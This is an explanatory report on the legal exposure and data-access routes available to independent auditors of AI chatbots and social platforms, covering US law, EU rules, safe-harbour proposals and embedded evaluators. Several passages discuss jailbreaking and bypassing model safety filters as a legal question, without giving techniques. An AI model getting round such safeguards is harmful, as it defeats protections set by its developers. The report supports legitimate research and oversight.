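A ChatGPT user who wants an account back has to ask OpenAI's support team. OpenAI's terms include no deadline or independent reviewer for these requests. In the US, most disputes go to binding arbitration unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI generally limits its liability to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. A researcher who wants to continue testing usually can't go straight to court, but OpenAI can do so to stop the researcher, because the arbitration rule has an exception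 for court orders against "unauthorized use or abuse".

### Is breaking the terms a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and allows civil lawsuits. On a broad reading, anyone who broke a website's terms exceeded their authorised access, so a researcher who used a fake account against those terms would have committed a crime.

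In 2016 four academics, including Christian Sandvig, challenged that reading in court. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by posting fake job seekers and vacancies. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was lawful. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

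The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer in Georgia had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. It reasoned that a person either can or cannot access a system, but it did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can bar access or whether a contract can too.

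A researcher who asks a chatbot ordinary questions from a working account has authorized access. Jailbreaks are less clear, since a company could argue that a safety filter is a limit on access. Opening a new account after a ban carries the most legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

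In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, against their terms, was not enough to justify charges. That covers the classic discrimination audit fairly well. However, the protection for security research depends on testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and biased salary advice is neither. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

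### Contract and copyright claims

A company may find breach of contract easier to prove than hacking, though breach is not a crime. When LinkedIn tried to stop a business called hiQ from scraping public profiles, an appeals court found in 2022 that the scraping probably did not violate the computer-crime law. Later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

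A company suing for damages normally has to show that the breach cost it money, which would be difficult if the researcher had paid for every query. In November 2024, X, formerly Twitter, tried to avoid that problem by adding to its terms a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. Universities may also have to cover an AI company's costs if their use of its services leads a third party to sue. OpenAI requires this of organisations, as far as the law allows.

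Copyright law adds a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures, such as the encryption on a film, that control access to copyrighted works. Software is also copyrighted, so researchers feared that getting round a model's safeguards might break this law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In 2024, academics supported a petition, filed the year before, for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI.

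The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption from section 1201 in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights had accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the obstacles came mainly from account bans, usage limits and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. The decision did not settle whether jailbreaking counts as circumvention, so researchers still don't know whether they need an exemption. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

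### What platforms have done to researchers

In one of the clearest cases of a platform shutting out academic auditors, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory in August 2021. Volunteers for the project had installed a browser plug-in that copied the political advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanations of why it had shown them. Facebook told the team in October 2020 to stop and delete the data, but the researchers refused. When Facebook disabled their accounts, they also lost access to its official advertising archive.

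Facebook said it was protecting privacy in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research. Facebook conceded that the settlement had not required the ban, but did not lift the ban. Facebook never sued the team. That summer, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, ended a similar study of Instagram because it believed Facebook had threatened legal action, which Facebook denied.

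X did go to court, suing the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023. The non-profit had scraped posts for reports on hate speech and disinformation, and X sought damages for the advertisers it had lost. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argued in the case that companies should not use contract claims to recover for reputational harm caused by criticism. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, and X appealed. Kolodny quotes the judge's conclusion that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

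The decision helps researchers whose published findings cause a company to lose business, but it does not make scraping lawful. A platform that could show direct costs from the scraping itself would have a stronger claim.

In its other well-known suit, X objected to how the campaign group Media Matters had designed its test. Media Matters had published screenshots of large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X alleged that the group had produced them by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and refreshing the page until the pairings appeared. In effect, X accused Media Matters of running a sock-puppet audit with an account unlike any real user's, which is also the standard scientific objection to the method.

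X sued Media Matters in the US and abroad. In December 2025 a US appeals court lifted an injunction that had blocked the Irish case, because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A group that tests a global platform may have to pay for a defence in several countries, whatever the merits of the claims.

### Subpoenas and visa bans

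In 2025 the US government also took action against groups that monitor platforms. The FTC demanded documents from Media Matters in May. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech, and the agency appealed.

In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor their users. They included Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued, and within two days of the announcement a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. The government objected to the five's influence on content moderation rather than to any particular test, and none of them worked as a university auditor. Still, the risk of losing a visa might discourage a foreign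 graduate student from studying the same subject.

In 2025, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed records from non-profits including Encode and The Midas Project, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their criticism. Both had campaigned over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, so the subpoenas are evidence of pressure on critics but not of retaliation for testing a model.

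### How much of the deterrent is fear?

Much of the evidence that researchers are deterred is about the consequences they expect. In 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about the social media platform X. Most feared that the company would sue them over their findings or their use of data, and respondents reported 30 cancelled projects and 47 stalled ones. But X had ended free access to its data that year, so we cannot tell from the survey how many projects stopped for legal reasons.

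The evidence on AI models is thinner. Longpre et al. drew on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They describe researchers choosing milder tests than the subject called for, or sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. They point out that their sample excludes everyone who was deterred from starting, so it could understate the problem, but people with a grievance are also more likely to join such a project, which could lead it to overstate the problem.

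The paper reports no lawsuit by an AI developer against a researcher. Its closest example comes from the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking, and used this to try to have claims dismissed. The judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in 2025.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith. It would treat their work as authorised under computer-crime law, make no anti-circumvention claim, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. The second promise is needed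 because a company can also end a study by suspending accounts.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would also keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

These promises give researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, and in 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard of good faith that a researcher could defend in court. To protect researchers' accounts, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Failing that, companies could run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

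However, companies cannot waive criminal law. Producing certain kinds of sexual image is illegal in some countries, even as a test, so the paper asks governments for separate protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for protection to the US government in June 2024.

### What companies have adopted since

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. OpenAI had already responded to a draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour for security research to cover "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In a February 2025 brief, Stanford HAI reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, but this finding came from the same team's 2024 review.

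*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a later but cruder measure. It scored 13 developers on seven indicators of how they monitor their models after release, one of which was a published safe-harbour policy. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. The index measures disclosure, so a point for a safe harbour does not mean that the protection is broad.

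In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action against it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties sue them. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement named no AI developer as an adopter, and mentioned Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. HackerOne's text also covers only the adopter's own systems, so a bank that built its chatbot on another company's model could authorise tests of the chatbot but could not bind the model's developer.

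OpenAI and Anthropic have put more visible effort into bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Anthropic generally presumes that people who follow the rules of its vulnerability programme are acting in good faith, but it keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they are. The programme excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, which Anthropic invites researchers to report by email. The company also runs a bounty for model safety, whose participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

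OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of some safety problems that are not security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the program excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information anyone could look up. OpenAI selects the participants in its biology bounty and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

None of these bounties suits a discrimination audit well. A bounty hunter can demonstrate a flaw with one striking example, but the salary gap Born and colleagues measured appears only in the average of thousands of individually reasonable answers. Academics also cannot publish results that a bounty requires them to keep confidential.

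### Why companies hesitate

Companies have reasons for caution besides avoiding embarrassment. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can claim to be a researcher and send the same prompts a researcher would. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and propose judging people by their conduct afterwards, so that anyone who misuses the output or ignores the disclosure rules loses the protection.

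That works better for lawsuits than for accounts. A court can wait for the evidence, but a company has to decide whether to block a dangerous answer while the user is waiting for it. Approving researchers in advance would solve much of this problem, but it could exclude people like Southen who have no university to vouch for them.

Facebook had already seen research used as a cover for collecting personal data. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge, gathered data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Ad Observatory's plug-in, by contrast, collected advertisements from people who had chosen to install it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the code and found that it did not gather personal posts or information about users' friends. The privacy objection is weaker still for an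 audit that sends a chatbot questions from invented people.

Companies also fear that rivals will copy their models by sending large numbers of queries. A big audit might look similar in the server logs, but the two are easy to tell apart by how the answers are used. HackerOne lists duplicating a system to build a competing product as conduct that may not count as good faith, which leaves ordinary audits protected.

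When to publish is a harder question. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the date with the company to prevent harm to customers and others. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit before the company repairs it. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is that a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries, because users can allow for the bias as soon as they know about it.

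## What access can researchers apply for or claim by right?

Researchers who don't want to risk having their accounts suspended can ask for access instead. AI companies give academics free credits and accounts, and in the European Union the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal claim to data from the largest online services. The company programmes are easy to find, but they mostly offer what any paying customer could buy. Under the DSA, researchers can request records that customers never see, but regulators had not approved any requests for these records by mid-September 2026.

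### What the companies offer

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compares the public terms of programmes that give researchers access to frontier AI. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026. Ten offered advanced models or AI computing, named academics or non-profits as recipients, published their terms and were still taking applications. OpenAI and Anthropic run six of the ten.

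| Programme | What it grants | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 365 days |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | None |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | None |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | 365 days |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits for a project | None |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | A mixture | 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk work |

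Credits pay for use of a company's models, usually through the API. A seat is one person's account in a shared workspace. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups whose status it has verified. Its life sciences programme gives specialised access to organisations that pass a check. The other four schemes are a US government pilot that allocates computing time and credit awards from the University of Toronto, Stanford and a consortium in Connecticut.

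Nine of the ten programmes state who may apply, and five accept only certain types of institution. Those five would probably turn away an independent tester such as Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended.

As their names suggest, several of these programmes exist to help scientists use AI in their own fields. Their credits can still pay for an audit, and they help most when the auditor needs a larger sample. They do not provide deeper access, so a researcher who receives them still can't inspect the model's weights. Lavinda did not examine whether any programme lets recipients jailbreak a model or otherwise break the terms of service. Without written permission, a recipient should assume that the ordinary terms apply.

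The study also doesn't compare the models each award covers. Lavinda considered grouping the programmes by how capable their models were, but had not defined the groups in advance and dropped the idea. Ordinary credits are unlikely to help anyone who wants to test a model before its release, because they only work on models already on sale.

### Awards that researchers cannot yet use

Six of the ten programmes, including three of those run by OpenAI and Anthropic, do not specify how long access lasts. That makes it hard to plan an audit that repeats the same test every few months. Seven publish nothing about whether recipients used their awards or what resulted, so outsiders can't tell how many audits the programmes have supported.

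An AI model helped to code the documents in two passes that did not share results. Both passes identified the same programmes as leaving out the duration, but they gave the same answer for only five programmes on whether a recipient could start work without further permission from a university. One pass found no clear route from award to use in eight programmes and the other found none in nine, but these totals include cases where the terms were merely ambiguous. Both passes could also make the same mistake. The figure for duration is more reliable because it depends only on whether a document states a period.

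Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements that only a university could meet, but reports that both passes turned up just three across all ten programmes, and that the problems arose later, within the university.

Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace for a research team. The university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and what approval they would need. The system issued a ticket automatically, but nobody had given a substantive answer eighteen days later, and the university still had not replied when the paper came out.

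This is a single case, reported by the person who made the request, at a university the paper does not name. It shows that a free award can stall, but not how often, and 18 days is not long for a university office. Still, the request was among the least risky of its kind. An auditor who planned to invent users or provoke a model into giving dangerous answers would probably face more questions.

### Public data under the Digital Services Act

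Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services, and the law firm Pinsent Masons counted 28 after the additions of August 2026. Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors or fundamental rights (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). An audit for discrimination could qualify as a study of harm to fundamental rights.

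Paragraph 12 of the article covers publicly accessible data, such as public posts. A researcher applies directly to the company and does not need to work at a university. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, lists the conditions. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk, and must use it only for that purpose.

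The DSA does not define "publicly accessible". Daphne Keller's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) discusses the hard cases. In 2023 X temporarily hid all posts from anyone who had not logged in, although anybody could open an account. Some "private" Facebook groups have millions of members. Keller favours a broad definition, because researchers must still limit themselves to necessary and proportionate data. A study of health fraud might collect posts from a cancer patients' group but discard the names. Keller accepts that courts could instead exclude some of this material altogether.

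Paragraph 12 also weakens the contract terms that hinder auditors elsewhere. X, AliExpress and Temu all prohibited scraping in their terms of service, and the Commission treated each ban as a likely failure to give researchers the access the law requires. According to Keller, a platform can't cancel a legal duty by rewriting its contract.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. X's failure to provide researcher access was one of the three grounds for the fine. AliExpress avoided such a decision by making binding commitments.

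Access still varies greatly between companies. In March 2026, researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin presented results from a project that tracks applications. According to Bruns's notes on the talk, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (2026), X had rejected about three-quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters. The notes give no dates for the applications, so it is unclear whether X approved a larger share after the fine. Some companies had refused requests on grounds that the DSA does not permit. Approved researchers sometimes received incomplete data, which others discovered by comparing it with scraped copies.

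A researcher who is unlawfully refused access may have to rely on the Commission to act. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA. Peers also lists several cases in which companies challenge their designation as very large platforms. Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. A company that won such a case would no longer owe researchers access under Article 40.

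### Non-public data for vetted researchers

Paragraph 4 covers data that a company does not make public. Each EU country has a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which handles applications for this data and has to approve both the researcher and the project. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough. Coordinators handle applications as follows.

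1. The researcher applies through an online portal, with a separate application for each service. The application can go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country or to the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment.
2. The coordinator in the company's country makes the decision. For most of the large platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán. If the researcher applied at home, the home coordinator sends on an initial assessment, which does not bind the other.
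3. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to accept or refuse, and must give reasons if it needs longer.
4. If it accepts, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets out the data, the date and the method of access. The company might transfer files, or let the researchers work in a secure environment from which they cannot copy anything.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes.

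A company can object on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. The coordinator then decides. The detailed rules are in a "delegated act", the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Under its preamble, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal, but may justify a more secure method of access. The company can also ask for mediation, which is voluntary and does not bind the coordinator.

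Applicants must meet seven conditions. In addition to the conditions for public data, they must be affiliated with a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. Civil society groups that do scientific research can count as research organisations. Researchers don't have to live in the EU, but the risk they study must arise there.

Applicants must be independent of commercial interests as well as open about them, so disclosure alone is not enough. An AI researcher who has accepted credits from OpenAI might have to persuade a regulator that the gift does not compromise their independence before requesting OpenAI's data. The Irish guide does not specify whether past support from a company rules an applicant out.

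The approved team cannot share the data with other researchers or peer reviewers, or use it for a second project. A doctoral student who joins halfway through needs a new application, and so does a team that wants more time.

In return, researchers could see things that no black-box test can show. The European Commission's examples include the content individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of experiments on new features. Companies must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, and may not restrict the software they use to analyse it. If Article 40 had applied to Facebook's news feed in 2017, a researcher could have asked for the weight it gave to angry reactions, but only if they already suspected that such a weight existed.

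To help with that problem, companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold. Researchers may also request data that is not listed.

### The first applications

*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a first-hand account of a refused application. Goanta and Iamnitchi's three-person team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly boosted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and Coimisiún na Meán refused on 19 February 2026.

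The application failed on five of the seven conditions. The team had not provided enough information about its independence, its data security, its need for the data over the period requested, or what it would publish. It also failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because it sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not use officially. The disclosure of funding and the connection to a systemic risk were not among the failures, so the regulator seems to have objected more to the paperwork than to the research question.

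Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application like a grant proposal, but the regulator has to make a legal decision that someone could challenge in court. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which favours universities rich enough to spare such staff. The team also applied before much of the official guidance existed, so later applicants may do better.

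The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most concerned social media, and some AI features. At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Katrin Weller, of the German social science institute GESIS, said the same in a September keynote. Bruns (2026) recorded in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that coordinators had approved none of the requests for non-public data.

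Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) appear to contradict this in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. But AlgorithmWatch says only that it is requesting the data. It wants to know whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, and its request is an early test of whether Article 40 can support an audit of generative AI.

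Nearly a year without an approval is a poor start, but it is too early to blame the companies, because their chance to object comes after approval. The delay so far comes from applicants who are still learning the procedure and from a few regulators, above all Ireland's, who are applying it for the first time.

### What counts as data?

Some of those objections will probably be about the meaning of "data", which neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) examined the companies' comments on a draft of the delegated act and the catalogues they later published. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. Meta argued that companies should not have to create data they don't already have.

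The catalogues varied just as much. Meta and Google mostly pointed to existing datasets and APIs. TikTok, Amazon and Temu listed mainly numerical measures. The clothing retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including experiments on its features and documents about moderation. Annabell worries that a numerical definition of data would shut out researchers who work with internal guidelines and other texts. Goanta and Iamnitchi, for example, had asked for TikTok's internal rules for enforcing its standards.

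The narrow definitions are hard to reconcile with the delegated act, whose examples include much more than tables of numbers. Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they may request any type of data that meets the conditions. Meta's argument is stronger, because a company may object that it lacks the data, and the delegated act mentions nonexistent data as a possible justification. A platform could therefore have good grounds for refusing a request for something it never recorded. This gives companies a reason not to measure the harms they cause, unless another duty, such as the DSA's compulsory risk assessment, obliges them to.

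Article 40 is also limited for auditors of AI models because it gives access to data, while most audits of language models are experiments that produce new answers by questioning the model. A right to a company's records does not obviously include a right to run new tests on its model. The delegated act also does not list a model's weights among its examples, and a company would almost certainly object to a request for them on trade-secret grounds.

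### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. If a researcher applied for non-public data at the start of January, the 80 working days would end at about the end of April.

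The choice of category matters because ChatGPT does not always search the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but people also ask the chatbot to write letters or give advice, and it may do so without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging, so OpenAI could argue by analogy that its duties apply only to search.

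However, the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems". The chat function could be a related system, because the same model writes answers with and without search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for this but consider the question open.

Requests about search are the easiest to justify. Vetted researchers could ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and how often users then visit the sites. They could also request the results of experiments on new features, or records of changes to its moderation, following the delegated act's examples. OpenAI is bringing advertisements to ChatGPT across Europe, so researchers should also be able to request data on how it targets those advertisements. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of them.

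Records of real conversations would be the most valuable material and the hardest to get. They could show how often people ask for salary advice, and whether the gap that Born and colleagues measured appears in practice. But people tell chatbots about their health, money and marriages, so a regulator would probably insist on strong safeguards, perhaps a secure environment run by OpenAI. The request would also depend on whether the designation covers advice given without a web search. If OpenAI had never sorted conversations by subject, it could argue, as Meta did, that it should not have to create the data.

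Paragraph 12 might be more useful to auditors, depending on what counts as public in a chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Other people's conversations are plainly not public, but the status of answers to a researcher's own questions is less clear. Anyone can open an account and ask, much as anyone can type a query into Google, which suggests that the answers are public. But each answer is shown to only one person and did not exist before. If the answers counted as public, OpenAI would find it difficult to enforce its ban on automated extraction against a qualified researcher studying a systemic risk in the EU. Neither the Commission nor a court has decided this yet.

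The designation covers ChatGPT but not other products built on OpenAI's models, such as a bank's chatbot. A rival chatbot would need its own designation from the Commission.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has a separate route, aimed more at models than at the services built on them. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what is appropriate and says only that this may mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative processes".

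They propose three levels to fill the gap. The lowest combines black-box queries with minimal information and might suit a minor update to an existing model. The middle level adds grey-box access and substantial information, for models with a significant jump in ability. The highest would provide white-box access and comprehensive information, for the largest jumps or for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the test. They match these levels, in order, to the code's three phrases. If that match is right, a company that offers only queries can sometimes meet the code's standard.

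The length of access can matter as much as its depth. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluation periods of more than 20 working days at the long end of the range. For evaluators who have to wait for the commercial version, safety filters can hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the sample too small for a statistically significant result.

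The code also has a provision for models already on the market, under which signatories should give some independent evaluators free access, publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and not retaliate against good-faith testing. This is closer than Article 40 to what an academic needs to run experiments. But the company selects the evaluators, whereas under the DSA a regulator selects the vetted researchers. The code also mainly covers large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it offers little to someone who studies biased salary advice.

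### Britain and the United States

British researchers have lost access to social media data in recent years. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) recalls that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024, the year after X ended free access to its data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to create, through regulations, a right of access for online safety research. Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded taskforce on data access, was still arguing for better access in September 2026. One of her examples is Meta's new protections for teenagers, which the British government expects to reach UK users. Without the company's data, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the protections work.

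The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40. Its national research computing pilot, one of the ten schemes Lavinda studied, can give academics computing power to examine openly available models, but it does not require any company to hand over records. An American or British university team can apply to Coimisiún na Meán for a platform's data if the team studies a risk in the EU and satisfies European rules on moving personal data abroad.

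## What do researchers give up when a company lets them inside?

Researchers who have no legal right to a company's data may still see material that no outsider can if the company invites them in. But the company usually has a say in which questions they ask, how long they stay and which details they publish. The best-known academic example is Meta's collaboration with university researchers to study the 2020 US election. The academics controlled their papers but depended on Meta for the data.

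### The 2020 election studies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced the project in August 2020, two months before the vote. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 academics, who worked with Meta's researchers. They wanted to know whether the platforms were making Americans more polarised or less well informed. For the main experiments, they recruited consenting users, changed the feeds of a randomly chosen subset for three months around the election, and surveyed the participants about politics.

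The teams registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which made it hard for anyone to drop an awkward result. The lead academic authors had the final say over each paper. Meta agreed not to block a paper because of its findings, although it could check drafts for breaches of privacy or legal obligations. Meta paid the project's costs, but the academics took no money from it for their work. Only Meta's employees had direct access to the raw data on individual users.

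The first four papers came out in July 2023. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that put the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts but more political ones, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Users' polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change.

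A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and another showed 23,377 users about a third less content from like-minded sources. People without reshares saw less political news and knew less about current events, but neither experiment had a detectable effect on polarisation. The fourth paper used aggregated data on 208 million American users. Liberals and conservatives largely saw different political news, and most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false reached an overwhelmingly conservative audience.

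The experiments changed the feeds of thousands of people while their friends, newspapers and television channels stayed the same. These experiments cannot show how American politics would look if Facebook had ranked posts differently for everyone over ten years.

### Independence "by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's outside observer, published his assessment, *Independence by permission* (2023), alongside the first papers. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model for future work. Meta had helped set the agenda, and its employees knew far more than the academics about the company's data and code. The academics could ask only for things they knew existed, and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them about the rest.

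Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a related problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). After the vote, Facebook made a series of emergency changes to its feed to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud. These changes coincided with the feed experiment and reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, which the control group saw. Bagchi and colleagues put the reduction at roughly a quarter. Readers of the original paper might conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally shields people from misinformation, although the researchers tested it partly under emergency settings.

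Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was running at the time, and that they had already warned in their paper that results might differ at another time.

That defence holds for the comparison between the two groups, because both used Facebook during the same weeks. The comparison does not show what the algorithm does in an ordinary month, though most readers would assume it does. Preregistration and control over the text could not solve this problem. The academics would have needed Meta either to hold the feed constant or to supply a dated list of changes to print beside the results.

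### What AI companies offered in 2026

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

In private, both companies wanted more control than that. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies held out for strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by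 8 October.

The sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But it said that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. That amounts to a veto over those firms' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

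Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team of six from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

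OpenAI followed in November with four pilots. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each has an agreed scope and works in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, much as Casper and colleagues had recommended for white-box audits. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

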